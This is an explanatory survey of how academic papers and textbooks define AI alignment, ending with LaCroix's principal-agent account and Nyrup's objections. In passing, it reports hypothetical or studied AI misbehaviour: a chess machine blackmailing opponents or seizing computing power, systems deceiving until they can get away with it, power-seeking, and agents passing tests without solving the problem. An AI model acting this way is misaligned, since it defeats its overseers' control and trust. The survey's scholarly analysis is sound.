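# How academic surveys and textbooks define AI alignment

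## What a definition of alignment has to settle

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives roughly that wording as the common understanding, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) reports nearly the same sentence as the standard description. The problem exists because engineers train a modern AI system to score well on a measure they choose, then see what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. For example, a video service that trains its recommender to keep people watching will get one that does so even when they meant to stop. Researchers study the problem in today's chatbots and software agents, and also to prepare for future systems that may be too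 capable for people to correct.

Hardly anyone objects to that opening sentence, but it specifies very little. "Aligned" is a relational word, like "parallel", because a line can only be parallel to another line. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) starts from the same grammatical point. A definition of alignment therefore has to name both things being related and say what sort of match counts, which comes to five questions.

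1. What is aligned: a model, its goals, its behaviour, a set of rules, or a whole social arrangement?
2. With whom: one user, a company, a population, everybody?
3. With which target: instructions, intentions, preferences, values, or something else?
4. Is the match all-or-nothing, or a matter of degree?
5. Is alignment a property that a system has, or a process that people keep up?

A definition that leaves some of these questions open can still be useful, but two people can apply it to the same system and disagree about whether it is aligned without either making a mistake.

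### What is aligned

Much of the technical literature borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by trial and error. A policy is a system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and training adjusts the policy towards choices that earn high numbers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which an agent learns to find its way through mazes, and the reward function gives it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is whatever rule it learns for turning left or right.

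Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so the training score doesn't show which objective the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. The inner alignment problem, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, is to close this gap between the training objective and the objective the trained system pursues. The outer alignment problem concerns the gap between what the programmers want and the training objective they wrote down. Suppose they wanted the agent to leave the building, but half the doors open onto cupboards. An agent that reliably reached doors of every colour would have no inner alignment problem, but it would still not reliably do what they wanted.

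Strictly, the inner problem arises only when the trained system is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by some internal standard. Not every trained system does this. Hubinger and colleagues compare the inner problem to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children, though they do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

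"The model is aligned" could be a claim about an internal goal or about behaviour, and one claim can be true when the other is false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a common definition that covers goals, values and behaviours together. It adds that current research in effect deals only with behaviour, since scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, the most advanced systems have.

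Other papers apply alignment to things other than models. In *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), a norm, meaning a rule that governs behaviour, is aligned with a value if applying it moves the world towards states that the value favours. A speed limit could be aligned in this sense. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems and the institutions around them to be aligned together with what people value. They give the example of a trading bot that obeys the letter of financial regulation but not its spirit. The bot does what its operator intends, so it would count as aligned under a definition that covers only the bot and its operator.

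### With whom, and with which target

The trading bot is aligned with its operator and misaligned with nearly everyone else in the market. Authors often don't say whom they want a system to be aligned with. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Their annotators labelled what systems were meant to conform to in each paper, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". The papers were often vague, too, about which populations' judgments should count. The labels were based on titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may specify a target in the body, but Dönmez and Falenska also read a portion of the papers closely and found the same vagueness.

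The philosopher Iason Gabriel lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment. Preferences and values are the easiest to confuse. A preference ranks one option above another, while a value is something a person cares about across many situations, such as friendship or honesty. Preferences are usually measured by observed choices, so someone who scrolls through a social media feed until two in the morning is counted as preferring to scroll. The same person may value close friendships and get none from the feed. Edelman and colleagues use this sort of case to argue that a system serving the preference can erode the value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue more generally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are a poor stand-in for values.

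The word "value" adds to the problem because it also has a technical sense. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell complains that readers think he is installing a moral code in machines. He uses "value" as economists do, to mean how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". A paper on "value alignment" may therefore not discuss ethics at all.

Training practice makes the target of alignment even less clear. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for "a good answer", so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgments instead. A language model produces several answers to a prompt and people rank them. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions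 with human feedback*, used this method on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues describe their aim as alignment with users' intent, but the training data consists of people's preferences between outputs, and the people doing the ranking need not be the people who later use the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people now use "RLHF" loosely for a whole family of methods, some of which skip the second model and learn from the preferences directly.

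### How close a match, and for how long

Some authors treat alignment as a yes-or-no matter. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) assumes a "judge" function that returns true or false for each output of a system. A system is aligned if the answer is always true, so a single bad output in any circumstance disqualifies it. The paper proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system meets this standard. It reasonably concludes that engineers should build systems with guarantees from the start, but the result also shows how hard alignment is to verify when a definition requires every output to pass.

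Treating alignment as a matter of degree avoids an all-or-nothing verdict but leaves open how much alignment is enough. *Measuring Value Alignment* computes how much better one norm serves a value than another does, but sets no threshold for counting as aligned. LaCroix asks whether a system is "aligned enough", and for whom, so someone has to choose the threshold and take responsibility for it. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026), which covers collaboration between people and AI systems, replaces the single verdict with three layers: whether the parties understand each other's intents at all, whether the work keeps advancing, and how their chosen paths relate.

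The remaining disagreement is about time. If alignment is a property, someone can in principle test a finished system for it. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) develops this view about as far as any current work. It proposes breaking an intention into many specific requirements, training on some of them, and working out how much independent testing is needed to show that success carries over to requirements the system has not encountered. The paper leaves open whether the requirements capture the intention.

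Großmann doubts that any such test could settle the matter for good, partly because AI systems may change the values that people judge them by. But Großmann also insists that anyone testing for alignment must fix the target in advance. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its makers would have been delighted. If transformers later contributed to some disaster, a test based on eventual consequences would retroactively classify the old system as misaligned. Without a target fixed beforehand, people can call almost any harm "unintended", and calling a system "misaligned" means little more than that the outcome was bad.

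### Where the term comes from

Concern about alignment predates the term. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. He warned that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Around 2014 Russell began to call this the value alignment problem. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, he argued that a machine can be very good at maximising its utility function (the quantity it aims to make as large as possible) and still make stupid decisions if that function does not match human values. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned"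 if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. It was part of a research agenda announced that December by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of very advanced AI. Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when Taylor and colleagues (2016) were writing about "aligning advanced ML [machine learning] systems". Over the next few years, academics and industry researchers began using the phrase for ordinary systems as well as hypothetical ones.

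### Two short formulas from 2018

By 2018 two short definitions of alignment were in use, and later texts have adopted one or both. One of them comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which asks how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the user has some way to communicate what they want. The agent's policy maps the whole history so far to probabilities for its next action. A solution to the alignment problem is a policy whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions. The environment provides no reward function, because the objective is in the user's mind. The paper proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training the policy on it. This assumes that a machine can learn intentions accurately enough,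 and that for many tasks people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it.

They answer most of the five questions plainly. For them, alignment means aligning a system's behaviour with one user. They set aside whose preferences should count and how to combine different people's preferences. They also treat alignment as a matter of degree, and would settle for justified confidence that new systems are "more aligned" than current ones.

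Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave the other formula in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018): an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he called this property intent alignment. It covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill.

The two definitions differ on whether a well-meaning but incompetent assistant is aligned. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. Christiano considers the assistant aligned because it was trying to get whatever H wanted. Leike and colleagues require the agent to understand the user's intentions and robustly achieve them, which this assistant fails to do. They also think that a more capable agent might behave in a more aligned way, since it would be better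 at avoiding unsafe states, whereas Christiano says that more knowledge makes an assistant better but not more aligned.

Suppose an assistant runs every errand perfectly but intends to rob the safe after learning the combination. On Christiano's account, this assistant is misaligned from the first day. Read strictly, the definition from Leike and colleagues also rules out the assistant's policy even before the theft. A policy covers every possible history, including those in which the assistant learns the combination, so one that leads to theft in those histories was never a solution. But an employer sees only the histories that have happened so far, just as the designers of the maze agent saw only red doors.

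Both formulas have problems. Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", and it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He rejects the suggestion that a system tries to do whatever its training rewarded, for a reason Hubinger and colleagues also gave later: evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but humans are not generally trying to reproduce. He finds "what H wants" even harder to make precise. His formula also does not settle whether an assistant who tries hard purely for the wage is aligned. The behavioural formula of Leike and colleagues counts plain incompetence as misalignment, whereas Christiano would first want to know why the system failed. He prefers the narrow definition because a broad one includes problems that he thinks are less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

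## How textbooks define the value alignment problem

Researchers wrote the two 2018 formulas for other researchers. Students usually encounter alignment in a textbook, and what they learn depends a good deal on which course they take.

### The machine with a fixed objective

A general AI course may well use Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. They cover the alignment problem in the opening chapter of the fourth edition (2020), where they themselves argue that the field has been working from the wrong model.

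*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses the term "standard model" for the approach in which people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, or for finding the shortest route on a map, because such tasks come with an objective built in. The objective is harder to specify for a self-driving car. One might tell the car to reach the destination safely, but every road carries some risk from bad drivers and failing parts, so a car that put safety strictly first would never leave the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk the journey is worth, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for the passenger's sake, and these questions are hard to settle in advance.

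Russell and Norvig define the value alignment problem as achieving "agreement between our true preferences and the objective we put into the machine". In a laboratory, engineers can reset a system that has the wrong objective, correct the objective and try again. They can't do this once the system is deployed, and the more intelligent the system, the worse the consequences of a wrong objective. Even a chess machine would be unsafe if it could reason beyond the board. It might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time, or seize extra computing power. Russell and Norvig argue that none of this would be stupid or mad, because it follows logically from making winning the only objective.

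This definition compares an objective that someone wrote down with the preferences of the people it should serve. It assumes that people have "true preferences" and that the machine will pursue the objective people give it. The second assumption failed for the maze agent that learned to look for red things. Its designers had rewarded what they wanted, so by this definition they had no value alignment problem. The definition also leaves unclear whose preferences count. Russell and Norvig write "our" preferences in one clause, and in the next they want the machine's objectives aligned with those of "the human".

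### Machines that are unsure what people want

They propose building a machine that pursues human objectives but knows it is uncertain what those objectives are, rather than giving it a definite objective. Such a machine has reason to act cautiously, ask permission, watch what people choose and let them overrule it.

Several later chapters return to the idea. In chapter 16, Russell and Norvig show that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. Chapter 18 describes "assistance games", also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to achieve a person's objective without knowing at first what it is. Chapter 22 explains how a machine can infer people's preferences from their choices.

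Suppose a household machine is deciding whether to sell its owner's old piano. It assigns a 60% probability to the owner being glad, which is worth +10, and a 40% probability to the owner being upset, which is worth −10.

- If it sells without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it announces the plan and leaves the owner free to switch it off, the owner will stop only an unwanted sale. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

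The machine does best if it lets the owner control the switch. If it were certain that the owner would be glad, it would expect 10 whether it waited or not, so the switch would add nothing. More generally, let U be the unknown value of the action to the owner. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than E[U], the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of shutting down. Waiting is strictly better than both when U could be either positive or negative.

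All of this assumes that owners know what they want. If this owner makes the wrong call 40% of the time, in either direction, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is no better than selling without asking. If the owner is wrong more often than that, the machine should sell without asking. Russell and Norvig discuss this kind of problem in chapter 27. People's choices depend on their preferences through a very complicated mind, so it is hard to infer the preferences from the choices. People also may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group, in which case it isn't clear what a machine should do for them.

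The remedy also fits awkwardly with the definition. If a machine's objective is "whatever this person wants", that objective matches the person's preferences automatically, and any error is in the machine's beliefs about what the person wants. Christiano's assistant, who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, would have no misspecified objective. Russell and Norvig would presumably fault the assistant for being too sure that the person wanted apples.

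They admit that almost all AI research to date, and almost all the technical material in their own book, belongs to the standard model. Students therefore spend most of the course learning to optimise fixed objectives, which the first chapter describes as probably wrong in the long run.

### Three places to go wrong

In *Deep Learning and Ethics*, a chapter of Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, LaCroix and Prince (2023) want AI systems whose "'values' (objectives) are aligned with those of humanity". They use the quotation marks and brackets to warn students not to imagine that a neural network cares about anything. But humanity's values are values in the ordinary sense, so the definition compares a mathematical objective with what people care about. It is also more demanding than Russell and Norvig's about whom to include, because LaCroix and Prince want the encoded values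 to represent everyone, not only the culturally dominant parts of a society. They allow that there may be no single answer to which values are correct.

The value alignment problem can be divided into three difficulties: defining human values completely and correctly, encoding those values as a model's objective, and making sure the model learns to carry out that objective. Russell and Norvig's definition covers only the first two.

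In deep learning, the encoded objective is usually a loss function, a number that training is meant to minimize. LaCroix and Prince treat it as a stand-in for what people want, and they call the problem of closing the gap between the two "outer alignment". They again use chess as an example. If engineers reward an agent for capturing pieces, it may draw many games, because capturing pieces isn't the same as winning.

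Hubinger and colleagues originally reserved the term "inner alignment" for trained systems that search for plans by some internal standard of their own. LaCroix and Prince use it more broadly, for the problem of keeping a system's behaviour from diverging from the intended objectives when the loss function is well specified. They say this divergence can happen because training fails to find the best solution or because the training data is unrepresentative. This definition covers many ordinary machine learning failures. A model that misreads handwriting because its training data included too few left-handed writers would have an inner alignment problem, even though it has no goals.

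The boundaries LaCroix and Prince draw get harder to follow when they turn to particular topics. They describe PULSE, a program for sharpening blurred photographs of faces, which was trained mostly on pictures of white celebrities. Given a low-resolution portrait of Barack Obama, it produced an image of a white man. They discuss the case under bias, which they class as a problem of specifying objectives, but the fault lay in the training data, which by their own account makes it a problem of inner alignment.

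Their chapter places bias, moral decision-making by machines, transparency and explainability under value alignment, partly because they also treat the problem as one of delegating work to an agent. They discuss deliberate misuse in a separate section because a system can function correctly and still do harm. One of their examples is an authoritarian state that uses face recognition to identify and silence protesters. This division is hard to reconcile with the definition. If the standard is the values of humanity, a system that helps to silence protesters looks badly aligned however well it works. The case falls outside alignment only if the standard is the values of the government operating the system.

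### Alignment as a stage of training

In language processing, "alignment" has for some time meant something engineers do to a model. Jurafsky and Martin's online textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025 draft) starts from the failures of models that have had only pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next word in huge quantities of text. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When they asked it to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued the sentence in English, with the dog crossing the road. Such models may also produce abuse or dangerous medical advice. Jurafsky and Martin attribute these failures to the objective of predicting words, which they describe as "misaligned with the human need for models to be helpful and non-harmful".

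They use "model alignment" for two further kinds of training that are supposed to fix this. In instruction tuning, engineers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they train it on judgments about which responses are better, as in the RLHF method that Ouyang and colleagues used. A "base model" has been pretrained but not yet "aligned" by either method. Used this way, "aligned" describes a model's training history, so a model that has gone through both kinds of training still counts as aligned even if it invents medical facts.

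The scope of the word has changed even within the book. In a chapter from January 2026, Jurafsky and Martin list three stages of training and call only the last one "alignment, also called preference alignment", so instruction tuning no longer falls under it. In a new opening chapter, released with the August 2026 draft, they describe alignment as the goal that a model should do no harm and should behave in ways that "align with human needs and values". They give "value alignment" as an occasional synonym. They also call the concept "very underspecified", and ask whose needs and values it refers to and what happens when values conflict. Dönmez and Falenska's annotators had found similar vagueness in the field's research papers.

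This is a real change because a model can fall short of a goal, and Jurafsky and Martin list many ways in which current models do. But they also keep the older usage, in which preference alignment is a stage of training, now the third of four. The fourth stage trains the model on problems with checkable answers, such as how many slices of pizza someone eats in a day, and their diagram labels the resulting model the "final aligned LLM" (large language model).

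Jurafsky and Martin's examples of preference data show what models are trained to do more clearly than their definition does. In one, a parent who is going to the cinema asks a chatbot to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone. The preferred response refuses and suggests a babysitter. A system aligned with the user's instructions would have agreed to help, so the preferences that count here are not the user's. In another example, someone asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, since tomatoes are fruits. The rejected answer is "Yes". The preferred answer begins by admitting ignorance, then claims that all processed foods that come in a bottle are called smoothies in the US. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this is false, and that many preferred answers in such datasets are not very good. The training seems to help anyway, as long as the preferred answer is better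 than the rejected one. But moving a model towards the better of two answers achieves much less than making it agree with anyone's true preferences. Another language model can also do the ranking instead of a person.

The August draft's list of harms is very broad, covering emotional dependence on chatbots, loss of skills, flattery, stereotypes, cyberattacks, the energy that data centres use, concentration of wealth, and the possibility that advanced models will pursue goals of their own and cause mass harm. Some of these don't fit the definition well. For example, a model could act fully in accord with human needs in every conversation, and the data centre running it could still use just as much electricity.

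### Organising idea or one topic among several

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) covers alignment in one section of one chapter, about twenty of its nearly five hundred pages. The chapter is about making a single AI system safe, and it also covers monitoring, robustness and systemic safety. The alignment section discusses deception, including systems that behave well only until they can get away with behaving badly, then power-seeking, and finally techniques for controlling AI systems.

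Hendrycks's textbook covers much of what the other textbooks call alignment under other topics. It puts "proxy gaming", in which a system exploits the gap between a measure and what the measure stands for, under robustness. The chess agent that collects pieces instead of winning would therefore be an example of alignment in LaCroix and Prince's chapter but of robustness in Hendrycks's book. Questions about values come much later, in a chapter on beneficial AI and machine ethics that covers preferences, happiness and ways of adding up the welfare of many people. Hendrycks explains in the introduction that the safety chapters are about making systems safe, which leaves the question "if we can make them safe, how should we direct them?"

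Russell and Norvig make no such division, because they hold that having the wrong objective makes a machine unsafe. Hendrycks's arrangement lets a student ask whether a system deceives its operators without first settling what humanity values. But "alignment" then suggests being honest and controllable more than serving human values, and a perfectly controllable system may serve a bad purpose. He also leaves many present harms to other authors, including misinformation, loss of privacy, reduced social connection and environmental damage. Jurafsky and Martin discuss several of these under the heading "Safety and Alignment".

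Ethics textbooks vary just as much. Paula Boddington's *AI Ethics* (2023) starts from ethical concerns about developing and using AI, and links them to age-old questions about human life, value and meaning. A book with that starting point doesn't need to be organised around alignment, since a system can raise such concerns while doing exactly what its owner wants. LaCroix, by contrast, builds a 2025 textbook around the value alignment problem and treats bias, fairness and transparency as parts of it.

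### Whether two students would recognise the same problem

A student who learned about alignment from Russell and Norvig would see a clear case of the value alignment problem in the base model that answered a question about the moon landing with a request about gravity. Engineers gave the machine the objective of predicting words, which isn't what people want from it. A student who learned from Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 chapter would see a model that has not yet had its post-training. So far the two students could easily understand each other, because both books trace the failure to an objective that doesn't match what people need.

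The two students would disagree more once the training is finished. The second would now call the model aligned, but the first would want to know what it does when it isn't sure what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin report in the August draft, in a section on linguistic structure rather than the one on alignment, that language models avoid asking clarifying questions and so make incorrect assumptions about what users want. In Russell and Norvig's scheme, a machine asks when it knows that it is uncertain. To the first student, the trained model would look like the standard model again, with a better fixed objective.

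Conversely, the second student might not recognise the chess machine that bribes the audience as an alignment problem. The closest idea in the August draft is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Jurafsky and Martin use it to explain why tuning a translation system to maximise word overlap may make its translations worse, and they treat this as a matter of evaluation. A machine that seized computing power for its own ends would come under existential risk, which the draft covers in one sentence. The book contains most of the parts of Russell and Norvig's problem, but they are spread across sections on training, evaluation, linguistics and safety.

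A student who began with the August 2026 draft would find the first student easier to follow, because the draft would have taught them that alignment is a goal, that current models fall short of it, and that nobody has settled whose values it refers to. Russell and Norvig also discuss this last difficulty, among others, in chapter 27.

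## LaCroix's definition of misalignment as a principal-agent problem

LaCroix (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, defines the value alignment problem by the circumstances in which it arises, whereas most textbook definitions describe a match, for example between a machine's objective and people's preferences. He takes those circumstances from economics, where researchers have long studied what goes wrong when one person acts on another's behalf.

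LaCroix calls the familiar formula about human intentions or values the standard definition, and he used a version of it in his 2023 chapter with Prince. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024), he complained that it "raises more questions than it answers". Appealing to "the values of humanity" doesn't settle whose values count. The larger the group, the fewer values all its members share, until only words like "justice" and "welfare" remain, and these are too abstract to train a system on. LaCroix also criticizes a common refinement, which divides the problem into a technical part (how to encode values) and a normative part (which values to encode). Engineers learn from it that values matter, but not how to choose them. He adds that the field's history of worrying about hypothetical superintelligence can obscure failures in systems already in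 use.

### An owner and a hired manager

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Suppose a hotel owner hires a manager. If the manager works hard instead of coasting, the hotel's chance of a good season rises from one in three to two in three. (These odds come from a gold-mining example in Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar's *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, 2026.) The manager would need $3,000 to make the extra effort worthwhile.

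If the owner could watch the manager all season, the contract could pay an extra $3,000 for hard work. The two would still want different things, but the manager would work hard. Now suppose the owner sees only the season's results. A flat wage gives the manager no reason to work hard. A bonus for a good season does, but hard work raises the chance of a good season only from one-third to two-thirds, so the bonus has to be at least $9,000. The owner then pays an average of at least $6,000 for effort that would have cost $3,000 if the owner could watch.

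This is hidden action, which economists call moral hazard. The owner may also be unable to tell before hiring whether a candidate is any good, which is adverse selection. Or the owner and the manager may both know that the manager neglected the kitchens, but the owner can't prove it in court. LaCroix calls this non-verifiability.

LaCroix takes from this literature the result that conflicting goals are neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal-agent problem. They aren't sufficient because, in the idealised model, an owner who knows everything can write a contract that controls the manager completely. They aren't necessary because two people with the same goal can still fail to achieve it. In LaCroix's example, one player picks a number and both players win a prize if the other guesses it, but the guess will usually be wrong.

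His "structural definition" applies this framework to AI. The value alignment problem is a problem that arises from delegating tasks from a human principal to an AI agent. It can arise whenever either of two conditions holds:

- the agent's objective function (the formula that training optimises) is misaligned with the principal's true objective;
- there are informational asymmetries between the principal and the agent.

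The first condition uses the word "misaligned", so the definition relies on a prior idea of what it means for an objective to match. It explains where alignment problems come from better than it explains what alignment is.

LaCroix's papers also differ on how far the economic result applies to AI. In the 2024 paper, he argues that asymmetric information is necessary and sufficient for such problems, although the definition he quotes there contains an "or". In his April 2026 paper, a bad objective can cause the problem by itself when the agent is an AI system. A manager has their own wants, but an AI system has only the objective people gave it, and people can't specify that objective completely. The later view is more convincing because the economists' result assumes that a fully informed owner can write down everything they want, and nobody can do that for a chatbot, however well they understand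 how it works.

### Predictive policing on three axes

LaCroix says misalignment can arise along three "axes": objectives, information and principals. His main example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can decide where to send patrols.

The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal target captures what people want from it. On a charitable reading, the police want less crime. The software is meant to predict where crime will occur, but because nobody can observe future crime, it learns from past arrests. Arrests measure police activity better than they measure crime. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime but the police have patrolled one twice as heavily, that one will tend to have more arrests, so the software will rate it as riskier and send more patrols there. Those patrols will make more arrests, which the next version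 will learn from.

The information axis concerns what people can find out about the system. LaCroix gives each of the three economic problems a counterpart in AI. Adverse selection corresponds to the opacity of the model and its data when someone decides to use it. A police force buying the software may be unable to tell how good it is. Moral hazard corresponds to hidden internal workings, so the force may not notice when the software starts to fail in conditions unlike its training data. Non-verifiability corresponds to results that are hard to check. If officers make an arrest on a street the software flagged, they can't easily tell whether the forecast was good or whether they would have made an arrest on any street they watched that closely.

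The principals axis concerns whose objectives count. LaCroix divides the possible principals into "shareholders", who build, sell, use or regulate a system (whether or not they own shares), and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The software may suit its maker and the police chief well, while the residents of heavily patrolled neighbourhoods bear most of the consequences and have the least power to correct it.

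Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on another. For example, a police force could publish every detail of its software and still use arrests as the target. Progress on one axis can even make another worse, since consulting more groups makes it harder to write a single objective.

LaCroix says the objectives axis corresponds roughly to outer alignment and the information axis to inner alignment. The second pairing doesn't work well, because the maze agent that sought red things would still have had the wrong goal if its designers had known about it. Their ignorance explains only why they didn't fix it.

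### Aligned enough, for whom, at what cost

If LaCroix is right, we can't say whether a system is aligned until we name a principal. The policing software can be well aligned with the police force and badly aligned with the residents, and both are matters of degree. He thinks complete alignment, on every axis and for every relevant principal, is incoherent for sufficiently complex systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, comes closer to it than most systems because its target is narrow and easy to formalise and few people have a direct stake in it. He expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He calls this a "scaling hypothesis" and presents it as a structural claim rather than a theorem.

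He also argues that for complex objectives nobody can measure the degree of misalignment, even in principle. To measure the gap between a system's objective and the true one, someone would have to formalise the true one, and anyone who could do that would train the system on it instead. This seems too strong, since RLHF already relies on people to recognise good answers even when they can't define what makes them good. A panel of residents and police officers could judge a sample of the software's decisions and estimate roughly how badly it was doing, and for whom. If LaCroix were right, it would also be hard to say what "aligned enough" means.

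LaCroix argues that people have to decide under uncertainty, weighing possible harms against possible benefits, which makes alignment a matter of governance. Each axis calls for different institutions. Regulators, safety boards and liability law can restrict which objectives developers pursue. Audits and compulsory incident reports can spread information. Public consultation and democratic oversight can change who counts as a principal. He doesn't think a fair procedure for choosing principles would be enough, because people could agree on the procedure and still end up with a poor proxy inside an opaque system.

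### Nyrup's objections

The most detailed criticism comes from Nyrup (2026), a fellow philosopher of science who also teaches ethics to computer science students. In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, Nyrup warmly recommends the book and fully accepts the objectives axis because it replaces loose talk of "values" with concrete questions about proxies.

Nyrup is less persuaded by the information axis. In the economic cases, the agent usually knows more than the principal about its own abilities and conduct. A manager, for example, knows how hard they worked. An AI system may have no information about itself, or no way of using it as a person would. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar difficulty about the law of agency, which requires human agents to tell their principals relevant facts, because it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent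 "knows". LaCroix's practical concern is that people can't assess the system, which is a problem whether or not the system can assess itself, so he could drop the word "asymmetry" without losing much. But he would then have a weaker claim to the economists' results, which depend on the agent knowing things the principal doesn't.

The principals axis works less well. LaCroix uses it to cover harm to people who never use the system, including environmental damage and the unauthorised use of artists' work. Nyrup imagines a child killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, partly because she had no say. Calling her a principal hides this, since she delegated nothing to anyone.

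Economists describe such cases differently. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the ways interests can conflict when one party acts for another, including collusion between principal and agent against a third party. In that case, the agent harms the third party by doing exactly what the principal wants. In his April paper, which came out before the review, LaCroix explicitly allows a principal to be anyone the system affects, so he appears to have meant the broad reading.

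Nyrup suggests keeping the name "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and finding another name for the wider class of problems with delegation. This narrower definition could still include the maze agent, because LaCroix also counts training data as a proxy, and mazes in which every door is red are a poor proxy for mazes in general.

### Whether the definition is too broad

LaCroix says only that an alignment problem *can* arise when the conditions hold. If imperfect information were enough for one, every sum done on a pocket calculator would be an alignment problem, because most users know little about the calculator's circuits. The definition therefore identifies situations worth checking, but not which of them contain a misaligned system, and almost any use of a machine qualifies for a check.

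LaCroix seems content with a broad definition. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), an early draft of the 2024 paper, LaCroix describes alignment problems as ubiquitous, however narrow the system, and counts essentially any problem internal to a model as an alignment problem. This breadth has some use in a textbook because it lets students connect bias, opacity and privacy. It also means that when something is called an alignment problem, readers learn little about what is wrong or how to fix it.

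Other writers apply the same framework more narrowly. Rauba and colleagues recommend treating a group of AI agents as a principal-agent problem when there is both asymmetric information and a conflict of goals. Requiring both excludes the guessing game. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, goes further and treats misalignment as a quantity. In this economic model, a firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent cares about the firm's profit and also about a score that the owner doesn't value, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was for. The agent is misaligned to the extent that it diverts capacity from useful work to that score. An agent that honestly tries to fix a bug and fails has diverted no capacity, so its failure doesn't count as misalignment.

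Christiano's well-meaning assistant, who buys the wrong fruit, shows why this choice matters. The assistant has the right goal and lacks a fact, so the case falls under LaCroix's information axis, but it involves no diversion on Pinter's account. The narrower definitions better separate a system that needs more information from one that is pursuing a different goal, and the two need quite different remedies. But the policing software does what its makers set it to do, so a definition based on diversion would miss much of what LaCroix rightly wants to discuss.

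### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) made this comparison before LaCroix, treating a reward function as a kind of contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and people almost never manage to write one. For example, a farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has probably not discussed what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

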